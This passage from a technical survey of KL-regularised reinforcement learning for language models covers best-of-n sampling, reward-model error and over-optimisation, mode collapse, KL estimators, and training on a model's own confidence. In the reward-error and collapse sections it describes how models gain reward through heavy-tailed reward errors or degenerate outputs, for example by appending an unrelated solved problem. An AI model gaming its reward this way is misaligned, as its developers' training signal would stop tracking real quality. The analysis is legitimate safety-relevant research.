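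| Model | correct | common method | rare method | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Optimum, τ = 1 | 0.232 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| Optimum, τ = 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.406 | 0.045 | 0.408 |
| Optimum, τ = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 2.298 |

The common method stays nine times as probable as the rare one at every temperature, because both earn the same reward. The KL divergence never exceeds −log 0.1 = 2.303, so at low temperatures the penalty barely reduces the success rate.

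Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, show that for this kind of reward, if training follows an idealised path, a model's shortfall is τ times the KL divergence between its current and optimal success rates. At τ = 0.5, the starting model has a current rate of 0.1 and an optimal rate of 0.451, so its shortfall is 0.147.

In the Bayesian reading, the optimum is the starting model conditioned on the answer having passed an imaginary checker. The checker passes every correct answer, but also passes a wrong one with probability exp(−1/τ), which is 13.5% at τ = 0.5 and about 1 in 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Learning that an answer has passed raises the probability that it is correct from 0.1 to 0.451 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.9996 at τ = 0.1. A developer who sets τ = 0.5 is not estimating the error rate of the program that computes the reward, which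 may make no mistakes. The imaginary checker becomes unnecessary only as τ → 0, when the optimum approaches the starting model conditioned on a correct answer.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. Like the random search that Ortega and Braun describe, it draws n answers from π0 and returns the best. In the maths example, the result is correct with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If the sampler breaks ties at random, correct answers keep their relative probabilities, and so do wrong ones. The result is therefore exactly the KL optimum at some temperature:

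| n | correct | matching τ | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.190 | 1.338 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.354 | 0.890 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 0.079 | 2.302 |

A developer can thus reach the optimum without writing down a penalty, but has to generate n answers for every prompt.

When no two answers have the same reward, the match is usually only approximate. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, study how close it gets for long texts. Earlier work assumed that tokens are independent, whereas Balasundaram and Rameshwar let each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. They also assume that the total reward is a sum of rewards for neighbouring parts of the text. For texts of m tokens, they compare best-of-n with n = exp(mδ) to the highest-reward model whose divergence from π0 is at most mδ. As m grows,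 the KL divergence between the two, divided by m, goes to zero.

The theorem still allows the total divergence to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the text, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the text's length. With δ = 0.1, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples and one of 200 tokens needs about 485 million. The theorem also does not cover a reward that depends on the whole text, such as a person's judgement of an essay.

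Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for a single token without ties, best-of-n and the KL optimum with the same divergence have equal distributions only if rewards have a maximum and their shortfalls from it follow an exponential distribution. For example, suppose the starting model picks a number y uniformly between 0 and 1, and the reward is proportional to log y. Both distributions then have the density n·yⁿ⁻¹.

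### Text and tools

Adding a given token to a text has only one possible result, so plain text generation has deterministic transitions and the inference interpretation is exact. Zhang notes that when a model uses tools, such as a search engine, this holds only if what came before fully determines each tool's output.

Suppose an agent can use one of two search tools. One finds the right answer 60% of the time and the other 50%, at random, and the starting model uses each half the time. At τ = 0.1, an agent conditioned on success uses the better tool 54.5% of the time, while one that holds the tools' success rates fixed uses it 73.1% of the time. Lowering the temperature further raises the second figure towards 100% but leaves the first at 54.5%, because 6 in every 11 of the starting model's successful runs use the better tool.

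The KL-regularised objective itself still makes sense when tools return random results. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that an agent's shortfall on this objective equals τ times the KL divergence between its distribution over runs and the optimal agent's. Both distributions use the tools' real probabilities, so the target doesn't assume that tools return favourable results more often than they do.

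When tools return random results, it is harder to learn from answers that the starting model has already produced. If the model only generates text and total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal model makes no text more than exp(1/τ) times as probable as the starting model does. Liu points out that such a bound fails with random transitions. The ratio between the two models' probabilities also grows each time a tool returns something worse than expected, because the agent must then change its behaviour more to succeed. The stored answers may therefore contain few examples of what the optimal agent would do.

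In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply the Bayesian reading to agents whose parameters the developer cannot change. Their program starts several runs and trains a small model to predict future reward. It periodically drops unpromising runs and copies promising ones. In tests on online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, the method did better than prompting alone and, with enough runs, better than a model trained with reinforcement learning.

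Hwang and colleagues treat the tools' behaviour as part of the starting model, so their target includes lucky results. This is reasonable if the agent can try a task several times and keep the best attempt, since the lucky results in that attempt actually happened, but it would be a mistake to plan a single purchase this way.

### Errors in the reward

A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements, so it gives some bad answers high scores. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that if fine-tuning moves a model too far from its starting point in KL divergence, its quality by the true standard begins to fall. They called this over-optimisation, and it is the main evidence for seeing the KL penalty as a leash.

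The maths example shows when the KL penalty keeps wrong answers rare. Suppose that 1% of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. They earn the same reward as correct answers, so with the penalty they remain 1% of accepted answers at every temperature. Without it, a model that gave only these wrong answers would also be optimal. But if the wrong answers earn a reward of 1.2 instead of 1, their share rises even with the penalty, to 6.9% at τ = 0.1 and 99.6% at τ = 0.02.

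In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true quality plus an error, and prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Suppose the starting model has probability 1/t² of giving a useless answer with reward t, and fine-tuning raises this probability to 10/t. For large t, the average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence from the starting model approaches zero as t grows. If the original probability were exp(−t), which is a light tail, the divergence would approach 10 instead.

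| t | chance of the useless answer | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.00 |

If the error is heavy-tailed, the model can gain arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence. Its usual behaviour hardly changes, and its true quality stays about the same. The Gibbs identity fails here because Z is infinite at every temperature. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimum's quality rises without limit as τ falls.

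Selecting only answers above a high reward threshold, as best-of-n does with a large n, has similar problems. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, the average quality of the selected answers returns to that of the starting model as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues then scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards were mostly close to a normal distribution, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The tested models therefore seem safe from this failure, and a developer can rule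 it out by capping the reward.

However, light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee a good result, because errors are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF works with imperfect rewards.

Staying close to the starting model also doesn't guarantee behaviour that the people it imitates would approve of. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained to imitate people must assign some probability to behaviour absent from its training data. For example, if the starting model gives a plan a probability of one in a million, always following that plan produces a KL divergence of at most 13.8 nats, however harmful the plan is.

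One alternative is a penalty that grows faster when the model makes rare answers common. Liu cites an argument by Huang and colleagues for adding a χ² divergence, which averages the ratio π/π0 instead of its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, this divergence stays near 100 as t grows large, whereas KL falls towards zero.

### Variety among good answers

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that it prevents collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They compare two answers:

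log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/τ

If the starting model finds two answers equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at τ = 0.001, a common setting, the better answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as probable as the worse one. The worse answer still has a positive probability, but in practice it will never be sampled. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes the problem as concentration on a single region of high reward.

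The temperature can also decide which of two good answers dominates. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the starting model is e^1.9 (about 6.7) times as likely to give an answer with a reward of 0.75 as one with a reward of 1. After training, the two should be equally probable at τ = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.132, with the lower-reward answer more probable above this temperature and the higher-reward one more probable below it. In simulation, the preference switched between τ = 0.15 and τ = 0.10, as predicted.

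Lowering the temperature does not change the relative probabilities of good answers that earn equal rewards, so the rare method in the maths example stays less probable than the common one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they want every good answer to have a high probability. On the Bayesian reading, this result is correct because a passed test favours neither method. Better optimisation would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about the goal.

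GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward to make good answers equally probable. Each good answer gets a bonus of τ times the log of how many times less probable it is than the most probable one. At τ = 0.5, the rare method then earns 1 + 0.5·log 9 = 2.10 instead of 1. Both methods end up with a probability of 0.298, and the success rate rises from 0.451 to 0.596. They report that the change improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

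This change treats each distinct text as a separate answer, so it has the same problem with labels as the entropy bonus. If the rare method had ten equally probable wordings, it would become ten times as probable as a common method with a single wording. The change also discards the starting model's probabilities, which help indicate which accepted answers are sensible.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the reward term and describes the KL term as merely opposing it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the model chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The KL term can then be reserved for encouraging exploration or keeping the model close to its starting point.

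Another proposed remedy is to reverse the penalty and use the forward KL, KL(π0‖π). People often describe the forward KL as covering every good answer and the usual reverse KL as settling on one. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this description to examples in which a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, cannot fit a target with several peaks, whereas a large language model is much more flexible. Reversing the penalty changes the optimum to τ·π0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), with Λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. In the maths example, the new optimum is correct with probability 0.585 at τ = 0.5 and 0.911 at τ = 0.1. At the lower temperature it therefore keeps more wrong answers than the reverse KL does, but the ratio between the two correct methods is still nine to one.

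### Estimating the penalty

No one can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because it sums over all texts. Programs estimate it from the answers that the current model π produces. For each token, let ρ be the starting model's probability divided by the current model's. Two common estimators are

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The estimators K1 and K3 both have the KL divergence as their average. Suppose the current model says "yes" with probability 0.8 and the starting model says it with probability 0.5. K1 is 0.470 for "yes" and −0.916 for "no", while K3 is 0.095 for "yes" and 0.584 for "no". Both average 0.193 under the current model's probabilities, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

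Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that a correct average does not guarantee a correct update. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss function and differentiate it there. The second approach ignores the fact that changing the model also changes which answers it samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with a reward for correct answers, at temperatures from 0.05 to 1:

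| Estimator and place | Average update | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | correct | stable, best results |
| K1 in loss | no penalty at all | often unstable |
| K3 in reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in loss | forward KL for each token | stable, weaker results |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. For K3 in the reward, a single-token calculation suggests why training collapses. The update reduces KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π), so it pushes up the forward divergence, KL(π0‖π). In the yes-or-no example, this difference is zero at the starting model and −0.030 when "yes" has probability 0.8. It falls without limit as "yes" becomes certain, so the penalty rewards the model for becoming deterministic.

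Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, uses K3 in the loss. At τ = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6.2% on maths tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions for Qwen, and by a relative 15.9% and 3.7% for Llama. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which used a different algorithm and a smaller Qwen model, also found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL and K1 better than K3. The paper suggests that forward KL keeps more randomness than is useful for mathematics.

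### Dropping the penalty

Some recent recipes for training reasoning models, including DAPO (2025), leave out the KL penalty. DAPO also changed other parts of the algorithm, so its results do not isolate the penalty's effect. Shah and colleagues ran more informative experiments. When each update used fresh answers from the current model, lower values of τ gave higher scores with both stable versions of the penalty. The leash reading implies this result when the reward comes from a reliable checker. Science scores also fell as τ rose, so a stronger penalty did not protect these other abilities.

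The result was different when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a reasoning task called Countdown, using answers from copies of the model up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Large projects often use answers from older copies to save time. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, even at τ = 0.005. The checker was as reliable as before, so the penalty was compensating for stale data, not for errors in the reward.

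Training can stay stable without a fixed reference. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference to the current model closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. Zhang measures the divergence from the older copy of the model that generated the data and keeps no separate reference model.

A moving reference limits the size of each step but not how far the model can drift from its starting point overall, as with the repeated updates described earlier. Developers who want to preserve the starting model's style, or who do not trust the reward far from that model, need to keep the reference fixed.

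## Rewards computed from a model's own probabilities

Human judgements are expensive, and for many tasks no program can check an answer. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore trained language models on rewards computed from the models' own probabilities. One of these rewards equals the negative surprisal of the model's answer, so experiments with it show what happens when a model is trained to minimise the surprisal of its own answers.

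With entropy and self-certainty rewards, the model scores answers it has just written, whereas with answer-likelihood and information-gain rewards, it scores text from a dataset, which it cannot change.

### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Self-certainty is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution.

| Chance of wrong answer | entropy | self-certainty | log-probability of right answer |
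|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.020 | −0.916 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.511 | −2.303 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 1.614 | −4.605 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.511 | −0.105 |

The model can halve its entropy by giving the wrong answer 90% of the time. Giving the right answer 90% of the time would produce the same entropy and self-certainty, so neither reward favours the right answer. Only the last column differs between the two cases, and computing it requires knowing the right answer.

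Training on confidence pushes this model towards the wrong answer, which is already more likely. Suppose the reward for answer y is log π(y), where π(y) is the model's probability of giving that answer. One natural policy gradient update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η·log π(y)) and renormalises, where η is the step size. With η = 1, the update squares each probability and renormalises, so three updates raise the wrong answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.692, then 0.835, then 0.962.

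A weak KL penalty does not prevent this. With the same reward, the penalised objective is

−H(π) − τ·KL(π‖π0) = −(1 − τ)·H(π) + τ·E_π[log π0]

If τ is below 1, the model maximises both terms by always giving the answer that was most probable under the starting model π0.

Researchers call this sharpening, and it can still raise test scores. Suppose a test has 100 two-answer questions. The model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, so its expected score is 54. Complete sharpening raises the score to 70 but makes the model always wrong on the other 30. A verified reward could raise the score to 100, because every right answer had some probability at the start.

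### Training on confidence

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested two entropy rewards for an answer y to a prompt x. One scores the whole answer and the other scores each token, where y<t stands for the tokens before position t:

r(y) = log π(y|x)

r(y) = −Σ H(π(·|x,y<t))

The whole-answer reward is the answer's negative surprisal. The training loop has four steps:

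1. Draw four answers to a prompt from the current model.
2. Compute each answer's reward from the model's probabilities.
3. Subtract the average reward of the other three answers.
4. Raise the probability of answers with a positive result and lower that of the rest, with a KL penalty at τ = 0.001.

They used 35,000 maths prompts and 25,000 programming prompts, each with a different 7-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they trained on the same prompts with GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm, using rewards for verified answers. The scores are averages over five maths tests and two programming tests:

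| Training | maths | programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Low entropy, whole answer | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| Low entropy, each token | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| GRPO with verified answers | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO with verified answers | 43.9 | 27.5 |

Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to stop every reinforcement learning run early, so these scores do not show the effect of longer training. They expect supervised training to scale better.

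Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead reward average self-certainty:

r(y) = (1/|y|)·Σ KL(U‖π(·|x,y<t))

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Rewarding low entropy is equivalent to rewarding the same divergence with its arguments swapped. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends much more than entropy does on how improbable the unlikely tokens are.

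At each update, Zhao and colleagues sample seven answers to each of 128 maths problems. They subtract the mean score for the problem, divide by the standard deviation, and apply GRPO with τ = 0.005. For Qwen2.5-3B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K (school maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
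| GRPO with verified answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |

The programming result is striking because the training data contained only maths, but it depends on the KL penalty. Without the penalty, self-certainty training scored 8.1 on LiveCodeBench, below the untrained model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, self-certainty had no advantage over verified rewards, scoring 19.0 compared with 20.0 for GRPO.

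Zhao and colleagues also tried giving each answer a random reward of 0 or 1, which severely damaged the model. This suggests that a model's confidence carries some information about the quality of its answers, at least if the model already knows something about the subject.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* measures entropy over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths tests from 33.7% to 51.6%. The two-answer problem remains, however, if most of the model's answers have the same wrong meaning.

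### Predicting text from a dataset

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use a reference answer y* for each question, but no program or second model to compare answers with it. The model writes its reasoning z, and the training program then appends the reference answer. The reward is the probability of that answer:

r(z) = π(y*|x,z)

The program samples eight pieces of reasoning per question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. It also trains the model to give the reference answer after each piece of reasoning, weighted by r(z), so reasoning that points to a different answer has little effect on this part of the training.

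This reward is a probability, not its logarithm. If only one wording of the answer counts as correct, r(z) is the probability that the model would answer correctly after reasoning z, so its average equals the average reward from an exact checker. It also varies less from sample to sample than the checker's reward, because computing it doesn't require sampling an answer.

A log-probability reward can rank ways of reasoning differently from a probability reward, just as averaging log-probabilities favoured the robot grip that worked less often. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier methods based on log-probability did worse than methods that used verified rewards. But those earlier methods also trained the model on the reference answer at full weight even after bad reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the logarithm.

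They trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared the results with training on rewards from a separate verifier model. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, were:

| Model size | before training | verifier model | answer likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

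The method thus performs about as well as a verifier and uses less memory. However, Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. A correct essay can be worded in many ways, so any one reference text would have almost no probability. Even in maths, accepting several equivalent forms of an answer improved the results slightly.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, need only ordinary text. Before predicting the next token w in a document, the model writes some reasoning z. The reward is the gain in log-probability:

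r(z) = log π(w|x,z) − log π̄(w|x)

The baseline π̄ is a moving average of recent versions of the model, and it predicts w without reasoning. If the baseline gives w a probability of 0.4 and reasoning raises it to 0.8, the reward is 0.693. If reasoning instead raises the probability of a different token and lowers that of w to 0.1, the reward is −1.386.

Let q be the true distribution of the next token. Averaging the reward over q cancels its entropy and leaves

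E_q[r(z)] = KL(q‖π̄) − KL(q‖π(·|x,z))

This is the formula for the Kelly gambler's growth rate, with the baseline's probabilities as the bookmaker's odds. The average reward for reasoning is positive only if it brings the model's predictions closer to the true distribution than the baseline's are.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues choose one token per document, sample 16 pieces of reasoning in their main setting, and compare each reward with the group's average. They update only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. With Qwen3-1.7B, they compared this with ordinary next-token training on the same text:

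| Training | MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro after post-training | MATH500 after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 48.5 | 37.9 | 61.9 |
| Next-token prediction | 27.8 | 57.5 | 39.9 | 62.7 |
| Information gain | 34.6 | 58.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |

Writing the reasoning takes much more computation than ordinary training, so in another comparison Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave next-token training 35 times as much text to equalise the computation. Training on information gain still gave higher scores, with an average of 49.8 against 43.9 in maths, and 42.5 against 37.7 in science.

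The results for a 12-billion-parameter model were less consistent. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 24.2 to 53.1, but its score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, fell from 70.6 to 57.2. After identical post-training, the model with information-gain training scored 67.4 on MMLU-Pro and the model without it scored 61.8 when both chose the most probable token at each step. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues sampled answers instead, the model with information-gain training scored lower, at 67.0 compared with 73.2.

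Neither of these methods needed a KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues left it out, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that even a small one slightly reduced their scores. The data may already keep the model from drifting, but neither group tested this explanation.

### Collapse and sharpening

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several Qwen models on self-certainty and on both kinds of entropy reward. Scores generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes ending in collapse. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, they also counted right answers that the model had failed to put in the required format:

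| Updates | right, correct format | right, wrong format | all right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A test that requires the correct format would show a gain of 28 answers after 20 updates, although the model solved no more problems than before. By 40 updates, it solved 30 fewer. (Zhang and colleagues' text gives a final total of 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in their table.)

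They attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction, became less common as entropy fell. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether restoring those words would restore accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math, which had already trained on a large amount of maths, continued to improve.

Improvement also depended on the starting model's entropy, because a model that is already confident has less to gain from sharpening. Zhang and colleagues averaged the parameters of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. The mixtures with initial entropies of 0.489 or more improved substantially, while a mixture at 0.436 and the instruction-tuned model at 0.377 improved little or not at all.

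Entropy rewards also help little when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues found that they raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 40.6 to at most 41.6, while RLOO with verified answers reached 52.0. On a task that requires predicting an individual's values, entropy training raised a Qwen model's score only from 65.9 to at most 66.3. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across several model families, but some of the largest were in models that initially scored near zero because they often failed to follow instructions.

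Zhao and colleagues observed several kinds of collapse:

- With an entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating the same character whatever the prompt.
- With log π(y|x) as the reward, answers quickly became too short. Every token adds a negative number, so if each has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens earn −1.05 and a hundred earn −10.5.
- Dividing by the answer's length had the opposite effect, because a model can raise its average by adding predictable text.
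- When a frozen copy of the starting model computed self-certainty, the model learned to add an unrelated problem that it had already solved. Accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates.

Zhao and colleagues report that self-certainty remains stable when the current model computes it. Zhang and colleagues saw it decline, although both groups trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same maths problems with the same KL penalty. Their experiments do not show why the results differ.

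Other evidence suggests that these rewards mostly bring out existing abilities. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports large gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten updates, which is too little to teach a model much mathematics. Its 7-billion-parameter model had been trained from scratch on data with test questions removed, so remembered answers are unlikely to explain the gains.

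Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy without training, by adjusting token probabilities as the model generated text. This raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 4.6% to 10.7% on the main problems of SciCode, a scientific programming test. The gain is only about four problems, but it cannot come from new knowledge, because the model's parameters did not change.

Verified rewards may also work largely by sharpening. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Yang Yue and colleagues that training with verified rewards makes a single answer more likely to be right, but doesn't make it more likely that at least one of many answers is right. A checker can still favour a right answer that the model rarely gives, whereas a confidence reward favours whichever answer is already common.

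### Whose surprisal?

These results count against the claim that reward is simply negative surprisal under the agent's own distribution. A model that repeats one character with near certainty gets almost the highest possible reward, yet every research group would call it a failure because they judge models by accuracy. A model can reach the maximum reward of zero with any fixed answer to a question, so the reward does not determine which answer it should give.

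Ortega and Braun's agent maximises free utility, which adds entropy to average reward. If the reward is log π(y), this sum is zero for every policy, so maximising it gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. Sharpening happens only because the training objective leaves out the entropy term. Fixing the reward at log π0(y) does not help much either, because by the Gibbs identity the optimum at τ = 1 is then proportional to π0(y)², which still favours the starting model's most common answer.

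Soft actor-critic rewards high entropy, while Agarwal and colleagues reward low entropy, and both can improve performance. A robot learning from scratch has to explore, whereas a pretrained language model may already give the right answer more often than any other. This supports treating entropy as a tool, to be rewarded or penalised depending on the task, and weakens the case that more or less randomness is always part of the goal.

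Negative surprisal works better as a reward when the outcome comes from outside the model. The baseline in the information-gain reward is the same for every piece of reasoning about a given token, so this reward ranks reasoning in the same order as the negative surprisal of the real next token. The goal then comes from the dataset, and the model's probabilities measure how well it predicts the dataset's text. If a reference answer or a document is wrong, the reward favours reasoning that leads to the error.
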